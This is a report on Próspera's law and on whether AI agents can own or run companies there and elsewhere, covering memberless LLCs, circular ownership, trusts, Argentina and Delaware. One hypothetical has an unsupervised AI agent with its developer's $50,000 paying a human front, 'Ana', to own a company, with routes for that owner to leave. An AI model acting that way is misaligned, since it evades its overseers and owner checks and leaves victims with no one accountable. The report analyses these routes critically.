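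Rivals may enter at any price they like if they become residents or e-residents, reinsure half of their liabilities and keep 12 percent of premiums in reserve. But the zone is a small market, with 483 companies of every kind according to Brimen's website. If a rival charged clinics the same $7,080 and had to pay one claim for the full $500,000, the reinsurer would cover half, and the insurer would need a year's premiums from 35 clinics to pay the rest.

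The insurer of last resort, a single company, can refuse to cover a firm. Frazee's grounds for refusal include unreasonably high risk, poor qualifications, a lack of experts to check the work and a likely breach of Honduran criminal law. The firm can look for another insurer. If it finds none, it can argue before the zone's arbitrators that the refusal violates its rights as a resident, but the loser pays both sides' legal costs. The firm cannot open unless it wins.

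### A private court

The ZEDE law made arbitration compulsory for most business disputes. In Próspera, one side can start a case even if the contract has no arbitration clause, provided the dispute has a substantial connection with the zone or with rights under its law (Aceris Law, *Arbitration in Próspera*, 2026). Residents also accept arbitration in the Agreement of Coexistence, the contract each of them signs with the zone when joining.

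Cases go by default to the Próspera Arbitration Center, a Texas company whose senior arbitrators include retired Arizona judges. The centre also hears complaints against the council, the Technical Secretary and the General Service Provider. The centre and the developer are both claimants in the treaty case against Honduras, so a resident with a grievance against the zone has some reason to doubt the centre's independence.

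The centre offers private arbitration and a public procedure. For private arbitration, both sides must agree and pay a surcharge. The arbitrators generally give their award within 60 days of the end of the hearing, and claims of up to $250,000 can go through a faster version. In the public procedure, claims of $50,000 or more follow rules adapted from those of the US federal courts, which allow 21 days to answer a complaint and an appeal to a second panel. Brimen says the centre must resolve many cases within 60 days, compared with a Honduran average of about 20 months.

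When a final decision in a public case interprets the zone's law, it is supposed to bind later panels. The zone's arbitration statute requires the centre to publish these decisions in searchable form, but Aceris Law could not find a public database of them. If none exists, that is a serious defect, because firms in a common-law system need to read past decisions to know what the law requires.

Someone who wins an award should be able to collect it fairly easily inside the zone. If the centre issues a final award of $80,000 to a landlord against a clinic, the clinic's insurance has to cover it, up to the policy limit. The charter also lets the zone enforce awards by administrative action, without waiting for a court. A firm that defies the zone risks losing its Agreement of Coexistence, and with it the right to do business there.

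Collecting from someone whose money is outside the zone is harder. If the zone's own court cannot act, the charter's preferred route is a court in a developed country that has joined the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty on enforcing foreign arbitration awards. Aceris Law warns that such a court may ask whether both sides really consented to the public procedure. Someone who signed an Agreement of Coexistence would have trouble denying consent. A foreign customer who only bought something from a Próspera company has a stronger case for denying it, so a company that wants to collect abroad should put an arbitration clause in its contracts.

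### Tax on $1 million of revenue

Próspera advertises an effective business tax of 1 percent. The nominal rate is 10 percent, but the zone presumes that only a tenth of a company's gross income is taxable, a method modelled on Brazil's. A company that takes in $1 million from business in the zone is therefore taxed on $100,000 and pays $10,000. According to Astral Codex Ten, $1,200 of that would go to Honduras, $4,400 to the General Service Provider and $4,400 to the zone's government.

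The tax under this method doesn't depend on actual profit. If the company spent $400,000 and kept $600,000, it would owe $10,000, less than 2 percent of its profit. If it spent $980,000 and kept $20,000, it would still owe $10,000, which is half its profit. High-margin businesses therefore pay the smallest share of their profit, and an AI-run company with almost no payroll could easily be one.

Other taxes may also apply. Retail sales carry a 5 percent value added tax on half the price, which would be $25,000 if the whole $1 million came from retail sales. The annual land tax is 1 percent of the land's value, or $2,000 for a $200,000 plot. An owner who lives in the zone and draws a salary pays 10 percent tax on half of it. The Honduran tax code applies to anything the company earns elsewhere in Honduras.

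### How a clinic gets to sell gene therapy

Gene therapy treats patients by adding or altering genes in their cells. A clinic in Próspera reportedly charged around $25,000 for a single treatment, according to Heather Sullivan's article *You want to live in a Freedom City?* (Good Authority, 2025). Patri Friedman, who runs the Pronomos fund that invested in Próspera, signed a consent form and had gene therapy there. He also had his mouth bacteria replaced. Sullivan describes his treatments as unavailable in the United States.

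Sullivan does not report which rules the clinic chose, but its options were probably limited. Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2021 that the zone accepts any drug approved in an OECD country, though none of those countries has approved the clinic's treatment. Choosing American rules would make little sense because Americans cannot get the treatment at home. That leaves the rules of a more permissive country on the list, the clinic's own rules, or the common law with triple damages.

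In each case, the clinic needs an insurer. It submits its doctors' CVs, names an expert to vouch for its standards and shows the insurer its consent forms. If the insurer is satisfied, the clinic can begin treating patients under an interim policy while the auditor is still learning how it works. Próspera says a regulated business can reach the market in three to nine months for roughly $50,000 to $300,000, compared with 5 to 15 years and at least $300 million under US federal law. These are marketing figures, and they compare different things, because the US process includes trials of whether a treatment works.

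Sullivan's main objection is that Próspera has no equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration to assess safety. Próspera deliberately went without one. In its guide to the health industry, it says it prefers "self-regulation with clear lines of accountability" and proof that a business can afford to compensate people it harms. An insurer may well examine safety closely, since it pays for injuries, but it has much less reason to check whether a treatment works, because an ineffective injection that hurts nobody produces few claims.

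The compensation also looks low for an experimental treatment. If the $500,000 minimum cover is for the whole policy, 20 patients injured by a therapy would get $25,000 each, about the price of the treatment. The policy covers only claims that patients file while it is in force, so someone who fell ill five years after treatment would have no insurer to claim from if the clinic had closed. Zone law also caps what a negligent health business owes for pain and other non-financial harm.

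Sullivan complains more broadly that money buys power in the zone and residents become customers instead of citizens. The article quotes Paul Romer as saying that Próspera is not close to a model anyone would recommend for helping a country develop. Supporters could answer that Friedman knew what he was signing and that nobody else bore the risk. That is a fair defence of a wealthy investor's choice, but a weaker one for a desperate patient, who may be unable to judge the evidence.

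Próspera might also ban work that insurers are willing to cover. Goff told Astral Codex Ten in 2021 that he expected Honduran or international law to forbid extreme or irresponsible experiments in human genetic engineering. If the law allowed them, he thought insurers would refuse to cover them, and if insurers agreed to, the zone would find some way to ban the work, if only to protect its public image. A firm with a novel business therefore needs a willing insurer and must also avoid embarrassing the people who run Próspera.

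## Can an AI agent form and run a company in Próspera?

An AI agent can do most of the paperwork for a Próspera company, and Próspera has invited agents to do so since 2026. But a human or an existing company must first pass the zone's identity checks, and no published rule lets an agent own the company it forms. Founders then have to put little on the register about who owns or runs the company.

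### Joining the zone

Anyone who wants to form a company in Próspera must be a resident or an e-resident, or hire a legal representative who is one, according to Frazee's *Forming an Entity*. E-residency costs $130 a year and lets its holder do business and own property in the zone, and visit for 30 days a year. A limited form of e-residency is free. In August 2024, Próspera had 79 full-time human residents, 443 e-residents and 1,271 limited e-residents. It also had 230 registered companies and other entities, a little under half the number Brimen's website now gives.

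Próspera ZEDE takes applications from "natural persons", meaning humans, and "legal persons", such as companies, but has no category for software. In *What is the Agreement of Coexistence?*, Frazee lists the zone's requirements: a passport, proof of formation, and checks against Interpol records, US sanctions and money-laundering risks. The passport is presumably for humans and the proof of formation for companies. An AI agent has neither, so it cannot join in its own name.

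The zone can also turn people away for vaguer reasons. Próspera ZEDE's official publications include a 2024 clearance procedure for applicants who pose "reputational and social harmony risks". This procedure could plausibly apply to an AI-run firm with bad publicity.

A successful applicant signs an Agreement of Coexistence. Próspera says the ZEDE law requires everyone who enters the zone to sign one, and describes it as a literal social contract. The council approved a version for e-residents in spring 2021 (Próspera ZEDE, 2021). The council has since approved revised agreements, so some of the terms may have changed.

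Several terms in the 2021 version would be awkward for an AI agent. E-residency is a "personal, non-assignable license", so a human cannot sign up and then transfer it to software. The signer guarantees that they have the legal capacity to agree to arbitration, which an AI system lacks, and declares that they consent "knowingly and voluntarily" to the zone's government. The signer also guarantees that they have committed no crime or fraud in the past ten years. For a company, that promise covers its officers and directors.

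During the first year of the agreement, Próspera can end it for any reason with 60 days' notice. After that, it can do so only if the e-resident breaches the agreement and fails to fix the breach within 30 days. Próspera could therefore expel an AI-run company in its first year without making a rule about AI.

Under the agreement, each e-resident also makes a standing offer to arbitrate with anyone, including outsiders, whose claim arises from events in the zone or from the e-resident's openly acting as an e-resident. The claimant accepts by emailing the address on the e-resident's registration. This could help a customer of an AI-run firm who cannot find a human to complain to, provided the firm still has money when the arbitrators decide.

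### Forming the company

The founder can form a corporation, a statutory trust or a limited liability company (LLC), or can register an existing foreign company. A corporation has shareholders, who elect directors to run it. In a statutory trust, trustees manage property for the benefit of others. An LLC has members, who own it and can arrange its management almost however they like in a contract called an operating agreement. This flexibility makes the LLC the natural choice for an AI-run firm.

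The company then needs its own residency status, separate from the founder's. E-residency and full residency both cost a company $130 a year. Full residency also brings a legal stability guarantee, but the company must buy liability insurance for $260. Frazee advises that full residency gives the company the strongest case for being taxed and regulated under Próspera's rules. This matters more for an AI-run firm than for a clinic, because software running on foreign servers has little else to connect it to Roatán.

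| Step | Usual cost | Where a human comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Founder becomes an e-resident | $130 a year | A human shows a passport, or an existing company applies through its officers |
| Choose the type of company, name it and describe its business | None | Software can do this |
| Make a regulatory election, in the ten regulated industries only | Depends on the insurance | The insurer wants the CVs of the people responsible |
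| Appoint a registered agent with an address in the zone | $99 to $250 a year | A person or firm in the zone must agree to act |
| File the formation document | $150, or $50 for a foreign company | A resident normally files, through their own account |
| Sign the company's Agreement of Coexistence | $130 a year | Someone with authority signs for the company |
| Pass the ownership and background checks | None listed | The applicant identifies the beneficial owner |
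| Wait for approval | None listed | The General Service Provider, as registrar, handles the filing |

Frazee says the whole process can take less than a day. For a new e-resident LLC with the cheapest registered agent, the company's own fees come to $379 in the first year. Próspera advertises companies "from $280", which matches the filing fee plus residency and seems to leave out the registered agent that every company must have. Full residency, insurance and the most expensive registered agent bring the total to $790. From the second year, an annual report adds $100.

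Frazee's *Entity Documents* explains that the founder of an LLC files a certificate with the company's name, main office and registered agent. The certificate doesn't have to name the members or managers, and the operating agreement stays private. Someone forming a corporation has to name the incorporators, but they are only the people who set it up and may not own any of it. A statutory trust has to give contact details for at least one trustee in its annual report.

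A supplier who looks up an LLC will probably not learn whether a person or an AI system runs it. Próspera collects the beneficial owner's name as part of its checks, but the name does not have to appear in the certificate. Arbel and colleagues, by contrast, want the human owners of their proposed "A-corp" to be on a public record.

### What Próspera offers AI agents

Próspera's website advertises "legal personality, not personhood" for AI agents, but the offer so far covers only company formation. Próspera says an agent can form a company "end-to-end" through a public API, which lets a program communicate directly with the registry. It promises more capabilities but gives no dates. Próspera keeps its identity, sanctions and beneficial ownership checks and an audit trail, and says the same framework applies to agents and humans.

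Lawyers often use "legal personality" and "legal personhood" to mean the same thing, so the slogan needs some interpretation. Próspera's introduction says an agent would have the standing to own entities, among other things. It later says that an agent needs "an entity it can be associated with" and would act through companies formed in Próspera. Association is much weaker than ownership. For example, a bakery's bookkeeper is associated with the business and can order its flour, but has no claim on the profits.

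The identity checks pose a similar problem, because an agent that has to meet the same requirements as a human needs a passport. The checks much more likely apply to a human behind the agent than to the agent itself. Próspera may have found a way to identify an agent by itself, but it has not described one. Its sample commands begin with logging in to an account. It also offers a connection that lets Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, verify companies, draft applications and read documentation. An agent can do all of this for a human owner, as a paralegal would, without owning the company.

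Próspera cites no statute, regulation or council resolution for the offer. None of the titles of Próspera ZEDE's official publications from about late 2023 to 2026 refers to AI agents, and the zone's Entity Registry Statute dates from 2019, well before the offer. Próspera's only publication for AI agents is therefore a product page, which the developer can rewrite at any time. A new statute on company law would need six votes on the council and then go to CAMP. Delaware and Argentina, by contrast, are working on legislation, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) and *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (PYMNTS, 2026).

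Using software to file company papers is not unusual either. In June 2026, doola (2026), a business that forms companies for clients, announced that AI agents could use its API to set up an ordinary US company for a user anywhere in the world. Another vendor sells the same service through doola for $249, including the registered agent and the state filing. Naive's *Introducing /formation* describes a process that begins with an identity check. An entrepreneur who only wants an agent to handle the forms can get that more cheaply in the United States than in Próspera, and from a registry whose legal existence is undisputed.

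Próspera also tells agents that they need a registry that authorities recognise, but a year earlier, Próspera (2025) warned of "significant legal uncertainty" about the stability of its own registries and legal entities.

The offer may still be a useful sign of Próspera's attitude toward AI agents. An applicant can expect the registrar not to reject a filing just because software prepared it, and the zone may intend to go further. But so far, Próspera has made it easier for an agent to file for somebody else, not to have a company of its own.

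### Which AI-run firms the rules allow

A human can own a Próspera LLC and let an AI system manage it. Nothing in Frazee's guides requires an LLC to have a human manager. The system would probably not be a "manager" in the legal sense, because American LLC statutes generally reserve that position for a person or an entity. But the owner could write in the operating agreement that the company will follow the system's decisions on prices, purchases and hiring, and outsiders would deal with the company in the usual way.

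The rules for a corporation are probably stricter. The American Bar Association's model corporation statute requires directors to be individual humans, and according to Erick Brimen's website, Próspera borrowed from the association's codes, among others. If Próspera kept the requirement, a corporation needs at least one human on its board, although the board could still follow an AI system's advice.

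Regulated industries such as finance add another complication. Próspera requires a regulatory election from a financial company and also from its "natural person principals", the humans who exercise independent judgment in the business. If software makes all the lending decisions, perhaps nobody fits that description, though the drafters evidently assumed that somebody would. An AI-run lender could satisfy an insurer by employing a qualified person to review its decisions, but that person would have real power over the business.

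In a human-fronted firm, a director who approves everything without reading it may be breaching a duty of care. But directors owe that duty to the company, whose owners may be content with the arrangement, and in an LLC the owners can usually relax such duties by contract. Próspera's audit trail might show that software sent a filing, but not who decided that the company should enter a new market or stop paying a supplier.

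If a human front declares to Próspera that he controls a company but has privately promised to obey an AI system in everything, the zone could treat the declaration as fraud and end his residency. Under a side letter to the Agreement of Coexistence, residents who commit fraud can also owe civil penalties of up to ten times the resulting losses and legal costs. These penalties are serious, but the zone would first have to discover the private promise.

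Próspera has no published rule that allows ownerless firms or explicitly forbids them. The beneficial-ownership check should stop such a firm from joining, since its founder would have no human owner to name. Under international anti-money-laundering standards, banks and registries record the senior manager when they can't find a company's human owner, but an ownerless firm run entirely by software has no human manager either.

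A Honduran law published on July 3, 2026 created a central register of beneficial owners. According to KPMG (2026), companies must identify every human who owns 25 percent or more, directly or indirectly, and anyone else with effective control. An ownerless firm could not comply. It is unclear whether the law applies to companies in Próspera. It is not among the national laws that the ZEDE statute kept in force inside the zones, but Honduras has repealed that statute, and a Honduran official could reasonably insist that ordinary national law applies.

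A company could pass the check at admission with a human owner and lose that owner later. Frazee does not list an LLC's members among the required contents of the annual report, so the last human could perhaps leave without the registrar learning of it from the report. Legal scholars have worked out several ways to arrange such a departure.

### The memberless LLC

The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed the best-known method in 2014, using American LLC law. It works roughly like this:

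1. A human forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The human adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as an AI system decides.
3. The human transfers money or other property to the company.
4. The human resigns, and nobody replaces them.

If this works, the company keeps its property and contracts but no longer has an owner who could give the AI system different instructions. The method relies on LLC law, which lets members replace most of the standard rules with their own.

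LoPucki's broader category of "algorithmic entities" covers legal entities that no human controls, even if some humans still hold shares. LoPucki argued that algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of most types of company in most countries, so the memberless LLC is only one possibility. His main concern was crime. Software cannot go to prison, so a company with no human controller might do best in the businesses that prison deters humans from entering.

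The obvious objection to Bayern's method is that an operating agreement is a contract among members. Once the last member has left, it is unclear whose contract it is or who could amend it when circumstances change. A judge could decide that the legislature gave owners flexibility in running companies but never meant to let them create companies without owners. Bayern would have to rely on the wording of the statute, and courts do not always follow that wording to a result its drafters clearly did not expect.

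Many LLC statutes also directly address companies without members. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law for American states, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member and must then pay its debts and close. The act lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not among them. A founder can therefore argue that the operating agreement may override the rule. Wherever the act applies, Bayern's method works only if that argument succeeds.

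The model act's rule on LLCs without members may well apply in Próspera. Frazee's description of what an LLC's certificate must state follows the act almost word for word, including the "street and mailing addresses" of the main office. If the zone copied the rest of the act as closely, an LLC needs at least one member to form, and it dissolves after 90 days without one unless its operating agreement validly says otherwise. Arbitrators would probably decide whether such an exception is valid, and no published decision settles the question.

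To stay registered in the zone, a memberless company would also need a registered agent willing to serve it and someone to sign its reports. Próspera's code allows the registrar to dissolve companies administratively, which in American practice usually happens after missed reports or unpaid fees. Software could pay the fees on time, but it could not lawfully sign a report as an officer, so the company would have to hire a human to do that.

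A group at Brooklyn Law School considered making the AI system a member of the company instead. *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a Wyoming LLC organised as a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that makes decisions partly through programs on a blockchain. The system would manage the company or hold a membership interest alongside human members. It would vote, make contracts and owe duties to the other members.

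That would avoid the 90-day problem, but the clinic acknowledges that the law would first have to recognize the system as a legal person. A system with personhood could own property directly and would have much less need of an LLC. The proposal also includes humans, so the company would not be ownerless. An AI system has no better claim to membership under Próspera's published rules than under Wyoming's, because the zone admits only humans and legal entities.

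### Two companies that own each other

Circular ownership is meant to get around the 90-day rule. A human forms two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then resigns from both. Each company still has one member, which is a legal person, but no human owns either company, directly or indirectly.

This arrangement fits the wording of a typical LLC statute better than a company with no members does. It also lets each company formally amend the other's operating agreement. If the same AI system directs both, it can amend the agreements by having each company consent to the other's change.

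A court could reasonably see this arrangement as equivalent to a memberless company. Companies are required to have a member so that someone with a stake in the business can take responsibility for it, and neither Alpha nor Beta brings in anyone from outside. Corporate law has long restricted a similar trick, in which a subsidiary votes its parent's shares and so helps the parent's managers keep control. LLC statutes often lack an equivalent rule, but a court does not need one to disregard an arrangement that has no business purpose.

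The founder could probably register both companies in Próspera easily while still owning them. Each company would need its own residency and registered agent, so the two would cost at least $758 in the first year. The certificates would not show the circular ownership, because they do not name members. Próspera's beneficial-ownership check would correctly show a human owner at the start.

If Próspera asks for the ownership information again after the human leaves, Alpha and Beta can only name each other. A careful compliance officer would reject that answer, and so would any bank. The arrangement therefore depends on nobody asking again, which is a weak basis for a company meant to hold property for decades.

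### A trust as the owner

Under a purpose trust, a trustee holds property to carry out a stated aim instead of benefiting particular people. A founder could transfer all the interests in an LLC to a trust set up to keep an AI-run research company in business. The trustee would legally hold the interests but could not keep the profits. No human would own the company in the ordinary sense, but it would still have a member, so the 90-day rule would never apply.

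Traditional common law disfavors non-charitable purpose trusts because no beneficiary can go to court if the trustee misuses the money. Some offshore jurisdictions solve this by requiring an "enforcer" to hold the trustee to the trust's stated purpose. The American *Restatement (Third) of Trusts* is more restrictive, and generally lets the trustee spend money on a specific non-charitable purpose only for a limited time, normally no more than 21 years.

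If Próspera adopted this restatement in its code, a company could not rely on a purpose trust to own it indefinitely. A statutory trust might last longer, but its model American form is meant mainly for business, with trustees managing assets for investors, so it is not an obvious fit for a company that should have no investors.

Either kind of trust needs a trustee, and the zone would have no reason to accept software in that position. Próspera's financial authority has published rules for licensing trust companies and professional fiduciaries, so a founder could perhaps hire a licensed firm. That firm would have human managers and charge a fee. It would also have to exercise some judgment of its own, because a trustee who promises always to obey an AI system has arguably given up the duties that make someone a trustee.

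A trust is still the most promising way to create a company that no human profits from. Trusts are an old institution that courts understand, and a regulator can question the trustee. But the AI system remains under human control, because a trustee who thinks it is wasting the money or breaking the law can replace it, and may have a duty to do so.

### An agent with $50,000

Suppose a developer builds an AI agent that sells translations online, then stops supervising it. The agent controls a digital wallet with $50,000 in USDC, a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar. It starts an application to register a translation company in Próspera.

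The fees are not an obstacle, because Próspera's 2021 agreement allows the annual e-residency fee to be paid in USDC and the zone accepts cryptocurrency for filing. A translation company would not need to make a regulatory election, since translation is not one of the ten regulated industries. The agent can choose a name, describe the business and draft an operating agreement in a few minutes.

An AI agent cannot get past residency, the first step in the table. It would need a passport to apply as a human, or proof that the company exists to apply as a company. The API does not solve this, because the agent has to log in to somebody's account. An e-resident who lends the agent an account remains legally responsible for the application.

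The agent could try to form a US company first and then register it in Próspera as a foreign one for $50. But Naive's US service starts by checking a human's identity, so the agent would face the same requirement there. It could also pay a legal representative with Próspera residency to file. The representative would need to know who the client is, and a careful lawyer could not submit an ownership form that names no owner.

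So the agent needs a person to own the company. Suppose it offers Ana, an accountant, $5,000 to do this. Ana shows her passport, pays $130 for e-residency and forms an LLC for $379, naming herself as beneficial owner. She also has to explain where the money came from, which could be the hardest part because the agent does not legally own the $50,000. The developer might own it and could demand all of it back, including Ana's $5,000.

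If nobody objects, the new company receives $44,491. Its annual fees would be $459, which covers renewing both residencies, the cheapest registered agent and the annual report. At current prices, the company could pay these fees for about 97 years even if it sold no translations. If the company applied for a bank account, the bank would run its own checks on Ana.

The company now has legal personality and the agent can run it, but Ana is the only member. She can dismiss the agent, sell the company or take any money it does not owe to creditors. The operating agreement might forbid this, but the agent could not sue her for breaking it, and the company could sue only if someone other than Ana had authority to act for it.

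Ana could resign and leave the company without an owner, as Bayern proposed. If Próspera follows the American model act, the company would then have 90 days to find a new member, unless its operating agreement had validly removed the limit. The agent could keep selling translations during that time. But if the developer sued for the $50,000, or Próspera moved to end the company's residency, no human would have clear authority to hire a lawyer to defend it.

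## Would other zones and jurisdictions accept AI-run companies?

The translation agent in the last example needed Ana because Próspera checks for a human owner, and it would need somebody in most other places too. The two most ambitious plans of 2026, in Argentina and the US state of Delaware, would let an AI system run a company's daily business. But Delaware's plan keeps a person or another company behind the system, and Argentina's government has moved towards doing the same. Argentina's plan was still a bill in late September, and Delaware's legislature will probably not receive one before 2027.

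### Zones that write their own company law

A zone can accept an AI-run firm on its own authority only if it controls the law on who may own and direct a company. The financial centres of Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Astana have that power. Each has a basis in the national constitution and its own company law, registrar and English-language commercial court. Their main customers are banks and investment funds, which need foreign regulators to trust the registry. Registering an ownerless firm would put that trust at risk for a few hundred dollars a year, so these centres probably have little reason to be the first to accept one.

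Gelephu Mindfulness City, a special region that Bhutan's king announced in 2023, borrowed much of its commercial law from Singapore. Singapore's Companies Act requires every director to be a natural person aged 18 or over. If Gelephu applies that rule unchanged, an AI system could advise a board there but not sit on it.

The Catawba Digital Economic Zone has the business model closest to Próspera's. The Catawba Indian Nation, a tribe in South Carolina, created it in 2022 to register financial technology and cryptocurrency firms online. The tribe can legislate quickly, but the US Congress can limit its powers. Itana, a private developer, runs a zone near Lagos for online businesses. The zone is part of Nigeria's national free-zone system, so a national authority would presumably have to approve a new type of company.

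Liberland's founders claim a patch of land on the Danube between Croatia and Serbia, and they can write any company law they like without a higher government's approval. That independence is also a weakness, because no member of the United Nations recognises Liberland and a foreign bank has no reason to accept its companies.

Próspera's developer wants to build more zones after Honduras. Brimen says the new zones will come "on terms set by the host countries that want them", but he does not name any countries or mention AI firms. If the host countries set the terms, they will also decide how much company law each zone may write, and Próspera's invitation to AI agents may not apply in them.

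### What American states allow and forbid

In 2021 Wyoming passed a law that lets an LLC register as a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) and leave part of its management to programs on a blockchain. Such a program could, for example, pay a supplier automatically once two-thirds of the members had voted for the purchase. The members still own the company, and the law does not make the software a member. Legislators had in mind groups of cryptocurrency investors who wanted limited liability. An AI-run firm gains little by registering as a DAO rather than as an ordinary LLC.

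Idaho ruled out personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in statutes that also deny it to animals and parts of nature. Utah's law also forbids public bodies to recognise such personhood, so a status that an AI system obtained elsewhere would not count there.

These statutes probably don't ban AI-run firms. A court in Idaho could let an AI-run LLC sue for an unpaid bill without recognising the software as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers. That would stop a firm from openly appointing software to one of those posts, but not from appointing a human who leaves the decisions to software.

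### What Manfred actually filed

Da Costa reports in *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* that Manfred, an AI agent from a project called ClawBank, filed for corporate status, obtained registration documents and set up a digital wallet. All of this comes from the people who built it. Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, says that to the company's knowledge no AI agent had formed its own corporation before. According to an X account in Manfred's name, the agent also has a federally insured bank account and an EIN, the tax number the US government gives businesses.

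Da Costa names no state and gives no filing number, so a reader cannot look the company up. Its legal form is also unclear, since Conder calls it a corporation but Rentier Digital described an LLC.

The tax number, or EIN, is the most informative of the claims because it suggests that a human is involved. The US tax authority requires a business applying for an EIN to name a "responsible party", who must be an individual with their own tax number. If Manfred's company has an EIN, a person was named on the application. A bank would normally also ask who controls the company before opening an account.

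Most likely, software filled in and submitted the forms for a company with a person behind it, which is roughly the service that doola sells. That may still be a first of some kind. A company needs permission from a registrar and, in practice, from a tax office and a bank, so the X account's claim, "I do not need permission to exist", is wrong about companies. Manfred's company seems to have got that permission with Conder's help.

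### Argentina's "non-human corporation"

Argentine law currently requires a company's members to be humans or legal entities that humans represent, according to El Cronista. On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to overhaul the companies law, which dates from 1972. A week later, Milei wrote in the Financial Times about "non-human corporations" that AI agents or robots would operate. Human shareholders would be allowed but not required, PYMNTS reports.

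Press coverage often merges two separate parts of the bill. One would let a company operate through AI agents, with no employees, if it put the word "Automated" in its name, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval. The other would create a new type of company modelled on the DAO, with ownership recorded as digital tokens.

The bill requires more human involvement in a DAO than in the other type of company. A DAO's administrators must be human and identified in the public register. Only members whose identity the company has checked may hold or transfer a share. A founder, called the promoter, signs the formation papers. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) adds that the company needs a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply. Officials can ask how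 the software works, but they need a court order to see trade secrets. The company dissolves if its main program permanently stops working, or if somebody alters the program so that it no longer identifies the members.

Humans are liable for only some of the company's debts, so The Next Web overstates the case when it concludes that a human is still "on the hook for its debts". The promoter has unlimited liability for debts from the company's formation, but outsiders lose that claim once the company is properly registered. Administrators are liable for deliberate harm, abuse of their powers, and breaches of the law or the company's own rules. All other claims, including those for damage the software causes, are paid only from the company's assets. Suppose a DAO has $100,000, and its software wrongly cancels a batch of orders, costing customers $600,000. If the administrators broke no rule,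 the customers have only the $100,000 to share.

The automated company had fewer safeguards. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026), the original text let companies leave administrative decisions to AI without specifying a responsible human. The bill also lets one single-member company own another, and Marval notes that public registries could not add their own conditions. A registrar might therefore be unable to require a human at the top of a chain of such companies.

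Milei promised that companies would have to disclose their ultimate beneficial owners. That seems hard to reconcile with making human shareholders optional, since a company without any might have nobody to disclose.

Much of the bill would also give founders under national law what charter cities try to sell them. Founders could form a company by private document with an electronic signature, choose foreign law for its internal disputes and send those disputes to arbitration. They would then have much less reason to pay for residency in Próspera.

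The government defended the plan at first. On 24 June the minister for deregulation, Federico Sturzenegger, told senators there was no reason to think the new companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The country's inspector general of companies, Alejandro Ramírez, presented the bill with him (Senado de la Nación, *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*).

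By August the government had begun to retreat. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) describes weeks of objections, mainly to the automated companies. On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that somebody would have to be responsible for these companies.

iProfesional presents this as a requirement for a human, but the details it reports are looser. The responsible person could be a natural or a legal person, and Bullrich spoke of putting at least one legal entity with enough expertise on the management body. A legal entity can be another company, perhaps another automated one. Unless the final wording requires a human somewhere up the chain, two automated companies could each supervise the other, much like the two LLCs that own each other.

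Ten days later, *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* (Beraza, 2026) described continuing negotiations over changes to the wording that might win the missing votes, after the government had suffered a setback on a land law. The text was still a bill on 27 September, according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), in which experts call it a leap into the void.

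A separate bill in the Cámara de Diputados, Argentina's lower house, also covers automated companies and DAOs. But the bill, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, has "human responsibility" in its title and provides for identifying the real owners. The dispute in Argentina therefore seems to be less about automation than about who is responsible for it.

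### Delaware's supervised test

Delaware has a much more cautious plan, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). A state committee proposed the legislation in the summer of 2026, and Jenkins (2026), in *Delaware Contemplates an "Artificial Intelligence Company"*, expected it to reach the General Assembly in 2027.

An AIC could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with special rules. A committee would decide which companies to admit. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez list its members as the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the chief justice of the state's Supreme Court, the chair of its AI commission, and outside lawyers and technologists. The chief justice is an odd choice because disputes over an AIC could reach that court.

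An admitted company would have to hold enough capital and keep a log of what it did. It would also have to tell everyone it dealt with that it was a test entity Delaware did not endorse, when the test would end and how to complain. It could not do banking. Officials could suspend it, withdraw its authorisation or ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve it. The programme would end after 30 months.

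In return, the single member would not owe the company's debts unless they failed to fund it adequately or used it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law. Suppose an AIC has $200,000 in capital and causes a loss of $1 million. The victims can take the $200,000, but whether they get any of the other $800,000 depends largely on whether $200,000 was adequate funding. If the committee had accepted that figure, the member would have a good argument that it was.

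The plan also has to compete with Delaware's own LLC. If Nay's reading of existing law is right, an owner can put an AI system in charge of an ordinary LLC today and get much the same protection, without a committee, a log, warnings to customers or a 30-month limit. The AIC offers more legal certainty and some publicity. Careful operators may decide that these benefits justify the extra requirements, but the operators who most worry regulators probably will not.

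### Is a registered AI firm easier to hold to account?

Supporters say a legal form gives courts and regulators an entity to hold responsible. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez want a "defined target" for responsibility and damages. Milei told critics that regulators would deal with a named structure instead of unaccountable software. This argument has some merit, since a registered company at least has a name and an address for legal papers, and may have some money.

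These benefits come from the duties attached to registration, though, not from legal personality itself. A Próspera LLC is also a legal person, but its certificate can leave out its owners. Registration is also voluntary, so an agent run by thieves will not apply to Delaware's committee.

Milei also argued that AI firms cannot exist without limited liability, because nobody can predict what an AI system with independent judgment will do. PYMNTS reports that he cited *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a 2023 case in which a federal court in California found that a DAO could count as a general partnership, whose partners are personally liable for its debts. Milei took the ruling as proof that existing law fails autonomous entities. But one could as easily say that the law worked, because the people who had lost money had somebody to sue. The unpredictability of an AI system is also a reason to leave the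 risk with whoever chose to switch it on. An AI specialist quoted in the Buenos Aires Herald called the plan "programmed impunity", in which humans keep the gains while the blame falls on machines.

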